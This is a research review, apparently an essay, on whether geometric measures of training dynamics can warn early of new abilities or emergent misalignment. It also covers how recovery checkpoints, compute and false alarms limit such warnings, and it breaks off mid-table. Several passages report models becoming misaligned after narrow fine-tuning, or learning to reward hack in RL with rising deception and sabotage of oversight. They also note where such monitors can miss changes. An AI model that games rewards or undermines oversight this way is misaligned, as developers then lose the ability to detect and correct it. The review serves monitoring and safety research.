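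They then fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could therefore use the feature to check a dataset on a small trial run. But each mixture was used to fine-tune a separate model, so the results do not show that the feature rises before the behaviour within a single run.

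Nadaf's forecast is a lead in time, and potentially a very long one, because it uses only the first training step. It needs pairs of answers to the same question, one misaligned and one aligned. Let M be how much more likely the model is to give the misaligned answer, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, and let L be the loss on the fine-tuning data. With the optimiser Nadaf used, the first step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The forecast is

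R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

If R is positive, the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. Across questions, R correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far M had moved at checkpoints up to step 375.

The forecast predicts which answers will move much better than it predicts whether the training data is harmful. Insecure code scored slightly higher than the same code in an educational setting, but on a scale-free version of R, ordinary harmless chat scored higher than both. Models trained on the educational version also gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure-code models (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%). An alarm based on R would have to allow for this harmless movement, and it would still require examples of the harmful answers in advance.

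### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning is closer to how developers now produce new capabilities. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong answers in narrow subjects and found that it became more misaligned as training progressed. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), misalignment appeared when a model learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. This finding links two kinds of behaviour, so it isn't evidence that geometric signals precede harmful behaviour, but it does give developers a reason to check for cheating directly.

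The toxic persona feature hints that an internal signal could help give early warning. It was more active in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding problems, even though the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Such training also increased deception and sabotage of oversight, so the model was already misbehaving in ways that test did not cover. The feature was useful for detecting this harm, but the comparison doesn't show that its activity rose before the harm appeared.

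*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that monitoring outputs is not enough during reinforcement learning, because a model can exploit a flaw in its reward while its outputs change very little overall. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes one alternative, which detects cheating from the model's activations as it writes an answer. Such a detector could stop a bad answer before the model finishes it, but it tracks changes between tokens within an answer, so it does not indicate whether cheating will become more common over the next thousand training steps.

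### How far this carries over to a frontier run

These experiments resemble the last stages of a frontier model's training more than they resemble pretraining. Developers fine-tune large models on narrow data, some of which may be bad. Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest that the problem is worse in larger models, since only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. An alarm that worked only during fine-tuning would therefore still be useful.

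But early warning is a much easier problem in these experiments than in a frontier run. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs lasted about 40 steps, and most of Nghiem and colleagues' used 1,000 examples on a single subject. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and that narrow training probably made it one of the most noticeable changes in the model. In a frontier run, many other changes happen at the same time.

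A longer fine-tuning run caused false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues trained models for 626 steps on harmless instructions, and an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They fixed this by including the step number and fitting the alarm on another long, harmless run. When training all the weights, the drift reached its full size within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, so with a checkpoint every ten steps, the first measurement would already show the finished change.

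The evidence is even weaker for dangerous abilities. None of these experiments tracked how a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in someone else's system developed during training, which is a different skill from writing insecure code on request. Testing whether a geometric indicator gives early warning would require measuring it throughout a run in which a model goes from failing at such attacks to carrying them out, and comparing it with partial scores on the individual steps of an attack.

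## Does the signal survive when many skills are learned at once?

Measures that cover the whole model will probably miss most individual skills in a frontier run, because they add up the effects of everything the model is learning. Measures aimed at one chosen skill avoid this problem. But the best evidence that they work in a large model comes from a single task at 2.8 billion parameters, and that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

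Most experiments described so far trained a network on one task, or at most eight. A frontier model learns a huge number of skills from mixed data, and at any moment some are forming while others are improving or fading.

### How a sum hides one skill

Suppose a model is learning two skills. Skill A has a curvature of 100 along direction x, and skill B has a curvature of 1 along a perpendicular direction y. The total loss is the sum of the two:

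L = ½ (100x² + 1y²)

Then the model reorganises to learn skill B properly, and that skill's curvature rises to 10.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of skill B | 1 | 10 | Tenfold |
| Total curvature | 101 | 110 | +9% |
| Top eigenvalue (sharpness) | 100 | 100 | None |

A sharpness monitor would detect no change. Even if both skills used the same direction, sharpness would rise only from 101 to 110. With a hundred skills like A, it would rise by just 0.09%, from 10,001 to 10,010. Ordinary noise or a small change in the learning rate could easily hide that.

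Rare skills also produce a weaker signal, because the training loss is an average over tokens. A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 adds to that average only a ten-thousandth of the curvature it produces on the tokens where it matters. Induction heads help with nearly all text, but skill at exploiting one kind of software flaw would help with very little.

The LLC has the same problem, because the LLCs of skills that use separate weights add up. If the whole model had an LLC of 2,000, a rise of 5 in one skill's LLC would change the total by 0.25%. When Billa repeated the LLC estimate on the same checkpoints of a very small network, the results varied by up to about 5%.

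Billa's curvature measurements fit this account. When Billa measured sharpness separately for each task in the smallest network, it led in every hard case. It led in only 17% of cases on the Pythia language models, where Billa used random text that mixes all the skills. The two comparisons also differ in their models and tasks, so summing may not be the whole explanation.

Two other measurements on language models support the same conclusion. In three models of about a billion parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared each attention head's behaviour with the singular values of its weights, which describe how strongly the head stretches its input along different directions. In Pythia, these values reflected specialisation in general, since they were related to how varied a head's output was. But in all three models they failed to predict whether a head had specialised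 in one particular skill, induction, with no correlation stronger than 0.29.

*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) tracked how steeply a model's scores for possible next tokens fall from highest to lowest. In Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the slope rose from about 0.2 at the start of training to about 1.5 by step 8,000. That was close to its final value, with 94% of the 143,000 training steps still to go.

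### Billa's test on Pythia

RankMe can get around the summing problem, because a researcher can compute it on inputs from a single skill. Billa tested whether this works in models that learn from mixed text, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The test used seven sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Learning new labels from examples | 16 |
| Simple deductions | 26 |
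| Word analogies | 30 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 36 |
| Facts | 51 |
| Arithmetic | 200 |
| Random text | 200 |

As in the small networks, RankMe collapsed early in training. It fell by 50–90% on every set, reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, and then partly recovered. The same sets also tended to have high or low values across models, with a rank correlation of 0.964 between the smallest model and the largest.

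The lead did not recur for any of the seven sets. The clearest case is arithmetic, where the 2.8-billion-parameter model is known to change at about step 65,000. RankMe declined steadily on all seven sets between steps 50,000 and 80,000, with nothing distinctive around that point.

This could mean that RankMe gives no usable signal when a model is learning many things at once. The activations on an arithmetic prompt also depend on what the model has learned about digits, formatting and lists of examples, so a change specific to arithmetic may be too small to see.

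Or the test may have been too weak to find a signal. Some of the prompt sets were very small. With 16 prompts, the measured accuracy of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, which makes it hard to date a transition. The prompts also came from a different source than the training data.

The number of prompts can't explain the arithmetic result, though. There were 200, as many as Billa used for each task in the small networks. The result could still be due to the difference between the prompts and the training data, or to the spacing of the checkpoints, since Billa's first analysis used only 17 from the largest model. Neither explanation would reassure a developer much, because they would also have to watch for dangerous abilities using prompts unlike most of the training data.

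Billa later proposed a third explanation, that the seven sets were too easy for the larger models to show a lead. To test this, Billa screened seven more benchmarks for one that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned late. Billa chose logical deduction, in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues. The lead of about 49,000 steps came from this task.

| | 2.8 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
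|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe | 7.8, at step 32 | 6.8, at step 32 |
| Accuracy | 0% up to step 10,000; 24% at step 50,000; 50% at step 143,000 | Peaked at 28% at step 100,000, then fell to 4% |

RankMe had recovered by step 1,000, so the 49,000 steps seem to run from that recovery to the point where accuracy was 24%. But RankMe collapses and recovers at about this time on every set of prompts, including the easy ones. It also did so on logical deduction in the smaller model, which never got past 28% accuracy and then lost most of what it had learned. An alarm based on this recovery would have gone off near the start of training in both models. The long lead therefore has the same weakness as Xu's longest leads for the commutator defect, since an event that always comes early will be far ahead of any ability that comes late.

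### Splitting the loss apart

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced another approach, a method called POLCA that splits the loss by training example and by direction in weight space. Researchers can use it to look for sudden improvements that cancel out or blur together in the average, without having to name the skills beforehand.

The method starts by choosing directions. At regular intervals in training, it finds the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions it has already collected. It then works out how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each example. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of direction b to the loss on example x is approximately

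(gₓ · b)(Δθ · b) + ½ λ (Δθ · b)²

where gₓ is the gradient on that example, Δθ is the change in the weights and λ is the curvature along b.

Suppose the gradient on one example is 3 along the first direction and −4 along the second, and the weights move by 0.1 along each. Ignoring curvature, the movement along the first direction raises the loss by 0.3 and the movement along the second lowers it by 0.4. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net drop of 0.1, so most of the improvement along the second direction is not visible in it.

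POLCA adds up these contributions over the run to get a separate loss curve for every example and direction. It then groups examples whose curves bend at similar times, assuming that they depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a network of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, which involves carrying (7 + 5 puts an extra 1 in the next column). They checked whether any group of output digits consisted mostly of digits that needed a carry. They also counted how many groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off.

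| What the grouping used | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position (thousands, hundreds and so on) but not by whether they required carrying. The last two rows are encouraging for geometric indicators. The carrying skill was almost as easy to detect with random directions as with high-curvature ones, but only the high-curvature directions revealed many late breakthroughs.

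They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe, such as words that follow a comma. Along some directions, the loss on one group fell while the loss on another rose, so the average over both would change little.

In its current form, POLCA works only after the run has finished. It discards any direction along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, and it groups examples by their complete histories. It also dates each breakthrough by comparing the loss 100 steps before with the loss 100 steps after.

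A developer could try to adapt the method for live use by keeping directions from earlier in the run. But a sudden drop in the loss on carrying problems means the model is already learning to carry, so a live version would detect the skill as it arrived, with little advance notice. Kangaslahti and colleagues also name two obstacles to scaling the method: computing the high-curvature directions and saving checkpoints often enough. They analysed the addition network every 20 steps.

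POLCA may be most useful in research. After a run, researchers could use it to identify when particular skills formed, then check whether any geometric measure had changed beforehand.

### Do large models learn their skills at different times?

If most abilities formed together, a whole-model measure could still warn of a general change. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* provides the best evidence against most abilities forming together in a fairly large model. It studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

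The study recorded the checkpoint after which the model's loss on each training text stayed low, and matched groups of texts with similar benchmark questions. The model mastered different groups at different times. Its performance on the matching questions improved later, with a longer delay for texts it had mastered late, so it began to generalise at different times for different groups. Mathematics and coding scores began to rise only after the model had mastered much more of the relevant text than it needed for commonsense questions.

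The same study proposed two measures of how the model routes text through its experts. One compares the routes of different texts, and the other measures how smoothly a text's route runs from layer to layer. Both had correlations of 0.92 or stronger with benchmark accuracy in all four subjects. But these correlations used at most ten checkpoints, starting once accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Over so few points, almost any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly. The measures may be useful for tracking progress without a test, but the study did not show that they change before accuracy does.

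*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked how nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learned simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, although the timing varied. A developer could therefore use a smaller model to guess which skills a larger one will learn next. The order may not hold for complex abilities like finding and chaining software flaws.

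Some changes also appear to affect the whole model in the same way at every size. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. The models' predictions mostly followed the frequency of single words early in training, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. The frequency of words and short sequences, together with similarity of meaning to the surrounding text, explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words.

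This is a good reason to expect that experiments on small models can reveal something about large ones. However, it concerns how well models predict ordinary words on average, and a rare, dangerous skill would barely affect that average. A model could go through these phases on schedule and still learn such a skill at almost any point, so the regular phases are compatible with the scattered timing of individual skills.

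A measure aimed at a known circuit does seem to work even when a model is learning many skills at once. Howe looked for previous-token heads, the known precursor of induction heads, in public language models from three families with up to about a billion parameters. In the Pythia models, the precursor was well above its starting level after 1.07 billion tokens, when the models still had almost no ability to continue repeated patterns. That ability appeared by the next checkpoint Howe examined. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present after a billion tokens, but the ability was still absent. The measure worked because Howe knew which attention pattern to look for.

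### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning now produces many frontier abilities. It changes the weights quite differently from ordinary fine-tuning, which makes several weight-space measures less useful.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared public models of up to 30 billion parameters before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the stored weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on example answers usually left less than 19% unchanged. Part of this difference comes from how developers store the weights. In a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so a change of 0.00005 is lost when the weight is saved. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough to make such changes visible, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged showed changes. A monitor that compares 16-bit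 checkpoints could therefore miss many small changes.

The direction of the weight changes is a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly and favours directions of low curvature. Sharpness depends on the direction of highest curvature, so a model might learn a good deal without much change in sharpness. *ISO* (2026) found that a model can keep its new behaviour even with the singular values it had before reinforcement learning, so a monitor that tracked only those values could miss the new behaviour.

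The location of the weight changes probably doesn't identify the skill either. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In the block of layers they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The starting model heavily influenced which weights changed.

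*Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) proposes a somewhat different account, in which the part of the update that improves reasoning lies within directions the original model already used. Both accounts could be right if most of the change in the weights has little to do with the gain in reasoning. The total size of the change would then be a poor indicator of what the model had learned.

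Skills can arrive abruptly in reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which it had to program a factory to sort robots. The puzzles used a newly invented programming language, and the original model never solved one in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions failed at first, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 14 billion parameters.

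Partial credit gave only a limited warning here, because it showed that the model had made some progress but not when the jump would come. When Sun and colleagues trained on partial credit alone, the partial score levelled off after about 100 steps while the model still solved almost no puzzles completely.

The training log might have helped more. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four complete solutions per step. A developer could count these without any geometric measurement. Geometry would be more valuable for abilities that the rewards don't target. For example, a model might learn to get around access controls while learning to program.

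*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for such jumps. At first, the model almost never gets every step of a long task right, and the few rewards it receives come mostly from lucky guesses, so the gradients are close to random. Once correct solutions become common enough to produce a steady signal, performance rises quickly. When training mixes tasks of different lengths, the model masters them in a series of jumps, starting with the short ones.

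Under this theory, measures based on the gradient on a single task may have little to detect during the long wait. Activations might still give a warning, because they could change as the model learns the individual steps from easier tasks. Testing this would require combining the two kinds of experiment, since Zhu and colleagues didn't measure when a skill appeared, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure any geometry.

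### The gap in scale

The largest model in which a geometric measure has changed before a new ability is Pythia-2.8B, and that result has the weaknesses described above. For the other measures, the largest models are smaller still:

| Measure | Largest model with a lead before a new ability |
|---|---|
| RankMe | 2.8 billion parameters, on one task |
| Previous-token head score | About 1 billion |
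| Commutator defect | About 1.5 million |
| Sharpness on a single task | 405,000 |

The fine-tuning experiments on misalignment used models up to about 240 times the size of Pythia-2.8B, but they concerned a harmful tendency rather than a new ability.

Curvature can already be measured in larger models. Kalra and colleagues tracked it in OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Once the direction of the weight update is known, their method needs fewer than ten extra evaluations of the loss per measurement. They did not test whether curvature changes before abilities appear.

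A version of their method could also help with the summing problem. It measures the curvature of one loss while the model trains on another, and they used it to study the move from pretraining to fine-tuning and to guide the choice of data. A developer could measure curvature on a set of hacking problems while the model trains on its usual mixture, which would give a reading for that one skill. The developer would still have to choose the problems in advance, and the readings might be too noisy to use. In Billa's smallest network, sharpness on modular arithmetic ranged from 200 to 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps.

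## How much lead remains with coarse checkpoints?

Even if an indicator gave the same lead in a large model as in a small one, a developer could use only part of it. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the shorter leads from small experiments would shrink to a few hundred steps, and waiting for a second reading would use up the rest. Developers of large models seem to save recovery copies more often than that, and they could also measure during training, so testing time is probably a bigger obstacle than checkpoint spacing. In a realistic run, 975 steps last about six hours, while a dangerous-capability evaluation usually takes days.

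The delays add up as follows:

usable lead = lead − wait for the next reading − time to confirm it − time to compute it − time to test the model − time to decide

If the result is zero or less, the ability arrives before the developer has acted.

### The wait for the next reading

Howe found a median lead of 975 steps for induction heads. If a developer measures the indicator only at checkpoints Δ steps apart, and the indicator can change at any point between them, the wait for the next checkpoint is equally likely to be anything from 0 to Δ steps.

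Suppose checkpoints are Δ steps apart. If the lead L is shorter than Δ, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside the warning window is L/Δ, and one that does leaves L/2 steps on average. If L is longer than Δ, at least one checkpoint always falls inside the window, and the first leaves L − Δ/2 steps on average. Waiting for each further reading shortens the remaining lead by Δ steps.

| Steps between checkpoints | Chance of one reading in time | Average steps left after it | Chance of two readings in time | Average steps left after the second |
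|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 925 | 100% | 825 |
| 500 | 100% | 725 | 95% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 490 | 0% | None |
| 2,000 | 49% | 490 | 0% | None |

The averages count only the cases in which the reading comes in time, so the last two rows both show 490 steps. Wider spacing makes a warning rarer but does not shorten it when it comes.

Repeating the measurement on the same checkpoint with fresh data would reduce random error without using any training steps. It wouldn't show whether a rise lasts, though, and the commutator defect sometimes spikes and falls back. To guarantee k readings from successive checkpoints, a developer needs checkpoints at most L/k steps apart, or 325 steps for three readings within 975. Methods that look for a trend may need a much longer history. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, a 2026 study of Pythia and other networks,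 used five checkpoints, which on Pythia cover 5,000 steps.

### Published checkpoints

Most outside researchers have to work with the checkpoints that developers publish. Pythia has 154 per model, closely spaced at the start and then saved every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, the 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoint at step 116,000 is faulty, which leaves a gap of 2,000 steps there.

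*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and has published 267 for one OLMo 2 model. Other developers publish far fewer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and about 210 billion apart for the similarly sized Apertus-8B.

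In OLMo-2, Howe saw the precursor of induction heads but not the ability itself at 1 billion tokens. The next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion, already had both, so the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to about 21 billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a denser series for a different purpose, with 37 checkpoints about 2 billion tokens apart from the early training of OLMo-2 1B. Examining those checkpoints for the precursor and the ability could narrow the range considerably.

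In a larger model, the whole transition might fall between two checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) puts step 1,000 of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 8.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If the same holds for Olmo 3, both the precursor and the ability would appear before a checkpoint at step 1,000.

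Billa chose the checkpoint spacing and still faced this problem. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart up to step 10,000, 500 apart up to step 50,000, and 2,000 apart after that. In the smallest network, RankMe's median lead was 700 steps, which covers seven checkpoints at the 100-step spacing. At the 500-step spacing, a lead of that length would include a second checkpoint only 40% of the time, and at the 2,000-step spacing it would include even one only 35% of the time. The smallest network had learned all its tasks by step 44,500, but the next larger one learned its hardest multiplication task at step 56,000, where a 700-step lead would usually fall between two checkpoints.

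### Recovery checkpoints

A developer monitoring its own run can also use the copies it saves in case of a crash. The interval between these depends on how long a save takes and how often the hardware fails. A standard formula is

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured save times and failure rates during the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. A save took about 18 seconds and the run failed every 56 hours on average, which gives a best interval between saves of 45 minutes. The actual median interval in the main phase was 133.5 minutes. At that interval, saving took up only 0.22% of training time. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, so storage may limit how many a developer keeps, but the monitor only has to read each one before it is deleted.

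Other large runs save more often. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, used an equivalent formula and chose to save every 48 minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 30 minutes as a typical interval, citing reports on Meta's training and on a system called MegaScale. Developers also have a financial reason to save more often as clusters grow. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with 30-minute checkpoints, each failure while training Meta's Llama 3 405B wasted 4,096 chip-hours on average, and argues for saving at every step.

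Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months. With about 55 million tokens per batch, that is one step every 21 seconds, so the 133.5 minutes between recovery copies was roughly 370 steps if the run kept to its plan. At that spacing, a 975-step lead would leave about 790 steps after one reading and 420 after two. Recovery copies would therefore be frequent enough for a lead like Howe's, even at the longest of these intervals.

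### Measuring during training

Some quantities don't require a checkpoint. Training software computes the loss at every step, and the gradient norm too if it caps large gradients, as it did in the experiments of Xu and Billa. A developer can read these with almost no delay, but they haven't given much warning of new abilities. The best loss threshold in Howe's experiments gave only 50 steps of warning.

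A developer could also compute other indicators while training continues. For the commutator defect, Xu needed four gradient passes for each pair of batches (one pass for each step in each order) and used five pairs per reading, or 20 passes. If these batches are as large as the training batches, a reading every 500 steps adds 4% to the gradient passes, and a reading every 100 steps adds 20%. On the same chips, 4% would add about three and a half days to a 90-day run. Smaller batches would reduce the added compute but make the readings noisier.

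The table compares the extra computation needed to take one reading every 500 steps. It assumes that each gradient pass uses a full training batch, that a forward pass takes a third as much computation as a gradient pass, and that each iteration of the sharpness estimate takes the same computation as two gradient passes.

| Measure | Work per reading | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Forward pass on 200 prompts per skill | Under 0.01% |
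| Critical sharpness | 6 forward passes | 0.4% |
| Commutator defect | 20 gradient passes | 4% |
| Sharpness | 100 iterations | 40% |
| LLC, Billa's settings | 500 sampling steps | 100% |
| LLC, eight longer chains | 32,000 sampling steps | 6,400% |

Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next weight update would raise the loss. Kalra and colleagues find this rate by doubling or halving the learning rate until they have a range that contains it, then repeatedly halving the range. Measuring ordinary sharpness can take hundreds of iterations, and it requires second derivatives that the fast attention software developers use for large models typically can't compute.

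The last row uses the settings of *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which ran eight chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate. All the estimates for a training run took about one hour on a specialised chip, but the networks were small. Hoogland and colleagues needed up to 72 processor-hours for each run of their smaller network.

All of these measurements take longer in a larger model. Billa computed RankMe for 308 checkpoints of the two smaller Pythia models in about eight hours on a single graphics card, or about a minute and a half per checkpoint. The Hessian took about eight minutes per checkpoint on the same models, five times as long. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe took about 14 minutes per checkpoint. But a training step also takes more computation in a larger model, so the percentages in the table should stay roughly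 the same.

For some measures, most clearly the LLC, accuracy may be a bigger problem than computation. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the pull. They instead measured a form of curvature for each of the model's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Changes in curvature correlated with changes in each component's importance for matching brackets (median 0.51), though this mostly reflected a trend shared across the model. They measured both changes over the same intervals, so a lead of a few hundred steps would usually have looked simultaneous.

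Rounding errors may distort the commutator defect. If a gradient of length 1 were spread evenly over a trillion weights, Xu's measurement step would move each weight by about a billionth, but a 32-bit weight near 0.02 can change only in increments of about two billionths. Xu already enlarges the step when gradients are too small, but a very large model might need a step so large that the result no longer reflects the loss surface close to the current weights.

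### From steps to hours

A hypothetical pretraining run takes 350,000 steps over 90 days, or about 22 seconds per step. The number of steps is realistic because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which takes at least that many. In this example, the developer saves a recovery copy every 30 minutes, wants two readings of the indicator, and needs half an hour to compute it and an hour to decide.

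| | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 975 steps | | 6 hours |
| Average wait for a checkpoint | 15 minutes | 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Second checkpoint | 30 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Computing the indicator | 30 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Deciding what to do | 1 hour | 3 hours 45 minutes |

That is enough time to save extra checkpoints, switch on security measures that are already prepared, and perhaps run a few quick tests, but not for a round of automated tests that takes days. Faster steps would leave even less time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining phase of its 32-billion-parameter model took 44.5 days. That phase had 656,000 steps, so 975 steps took about 1.6 hours.

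If training continues during testing, a three-day round of tests requires a lead of about 12,000 steps in the hypothetical run, and a two-week assessment requires about 55,000. Leads might well be longer in a large model. Across 80 of Howe's runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the transition, leaving a lead of about 16% of the time the ability took to appear. If that held in the hypothetical run, there would be time for a three-day round if the ability appeared after about step 77,000, but time for a two-week assessment only if it appeared in the last few hours of the run. This is a large extrapolation, because the time to the transition varied only about threefold in Howe's runs and they all concerned one ability.

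A pause needs much less lead, because the ability can't develop further while the weights are fixed. The lead only has to cover the wait, the second reading, the computation and the decision, which together take 2 hours 15 minutes, or about 365 steps. The other 610 steps remain when training resumes, whether the tests took three days or two weeks. Even with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a developer willing to act on a single reading could pause in time in about 73% of cases. Restarting adds little delay. In Lablup's measurements, loading a checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average.

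But pausing training also stops the ability from forming, so the developer may have to alternate tests with short stretches of training. If the transition is 610 steps away and the developer tests immediately and then after every 200 steps, the fifth test would be the first one after the transition. At three days per test, training would have been halted for 15 days of a 90-day run by the end of that test.

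## How often would the alarm be wrong?

Nobody yet knows how often a geometric alarm would be wrong in a frontier training run, because most experiments count only the alarms that came before a known transition. Howe ran the strictest test so far and found no false alarms in 33 runs, but that result covers only one well-understood ability in small transformers and only a rule that combined an internal signal with a test score. Even a good alarm would often be wrong if dangerous transitions are rare or if the developer checks the indicator hundreds of times in a run.

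### The prosecutor's fallacy

Most of the leads in small experiments were found in hindsight. A researcher takes a run in which an ability appeared and searches the earlier measurements for something that changed first. This gives the probability that the indicator changes if a transition is coming, but a developer needs the probability that a transition is coming if the indicator has changed.

Statisticians call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose 1% of people in a city of a million share a murderer's blood type. That is 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, so a prosecutor would be wrong to argue from the blood type alone that a suspect who has it is 99% likely to be guilty.

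Ecologists have run into this problem when looking for signs that a lake or fishery is about to collapse, such as wider swings in a population. They can rarely cause a collapse on purpose, so they have often tested these signs on historical ones. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated populations that could collapse purely by chance, and examined 266 that did. The usual warning signs appeared at an elevated rate, even though nothing had been pushing these populations towards collapse. Choosing cases because they ended in a collapse also selects for unusual behaviour just before it. Experiments avoid this problem if they repeat the same conditions many times and keep the cases where nothing happened.

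Boettiger and Hastings estimated the error rates in a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). They used three records: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core from before a glaciation. For each record, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system heading for collapse, then generated 500 artificial records from each model. They then checked how well rising variance distinguished the two sets of artificial records.

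| Record | False alarms if the threshold catches 90% of collapses | Collapses caught if false alarms stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 25% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 5.0% |
| Ice core | 93% | 5.4% |

On the two real records, rising variance did hardly better than chance. Boettiger and Hastings regard this as a best case, because every simulated collapse was of the kind the theory of warning signs covers. Comparing the two fitted models directly worked much better on these records, with false-alarm rates of 35% and 0% at the same 90% detection rate. But that method needs a reasonable model of how the system behaves near a transition, and nobody has one for a frontier training run.

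*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that shifts that happen purely by chance give no warning. This could apply to neural networks too, since Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed alone could decide whether a small model acquired an ability. No indicator could give much notice if the outcome depends on which batch the model happens to see shortly before the jump, but if it depends on the starting weights, a sign could be there from the beginning.

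Choosing thresholds after seeing the results makes the problem worse. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a signal, computed from activations, that separated a disturbed image-recognition run from a healthy one within 25 batches, when the training losses were still almost equal. According to the paper, the threshold was a rule of thumb picked after the fact, and each condition had only one run. The early change in that example also preceded an improvement in the network, so the signal didn't indicate whether the change was for better or worse.

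### Rare dangers and repeated checks

Suppose 5% of 1,000 training runs contain a dangerous transition, and the alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and in 5% of the others.

| | Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous transition | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| No dangerous transition | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |

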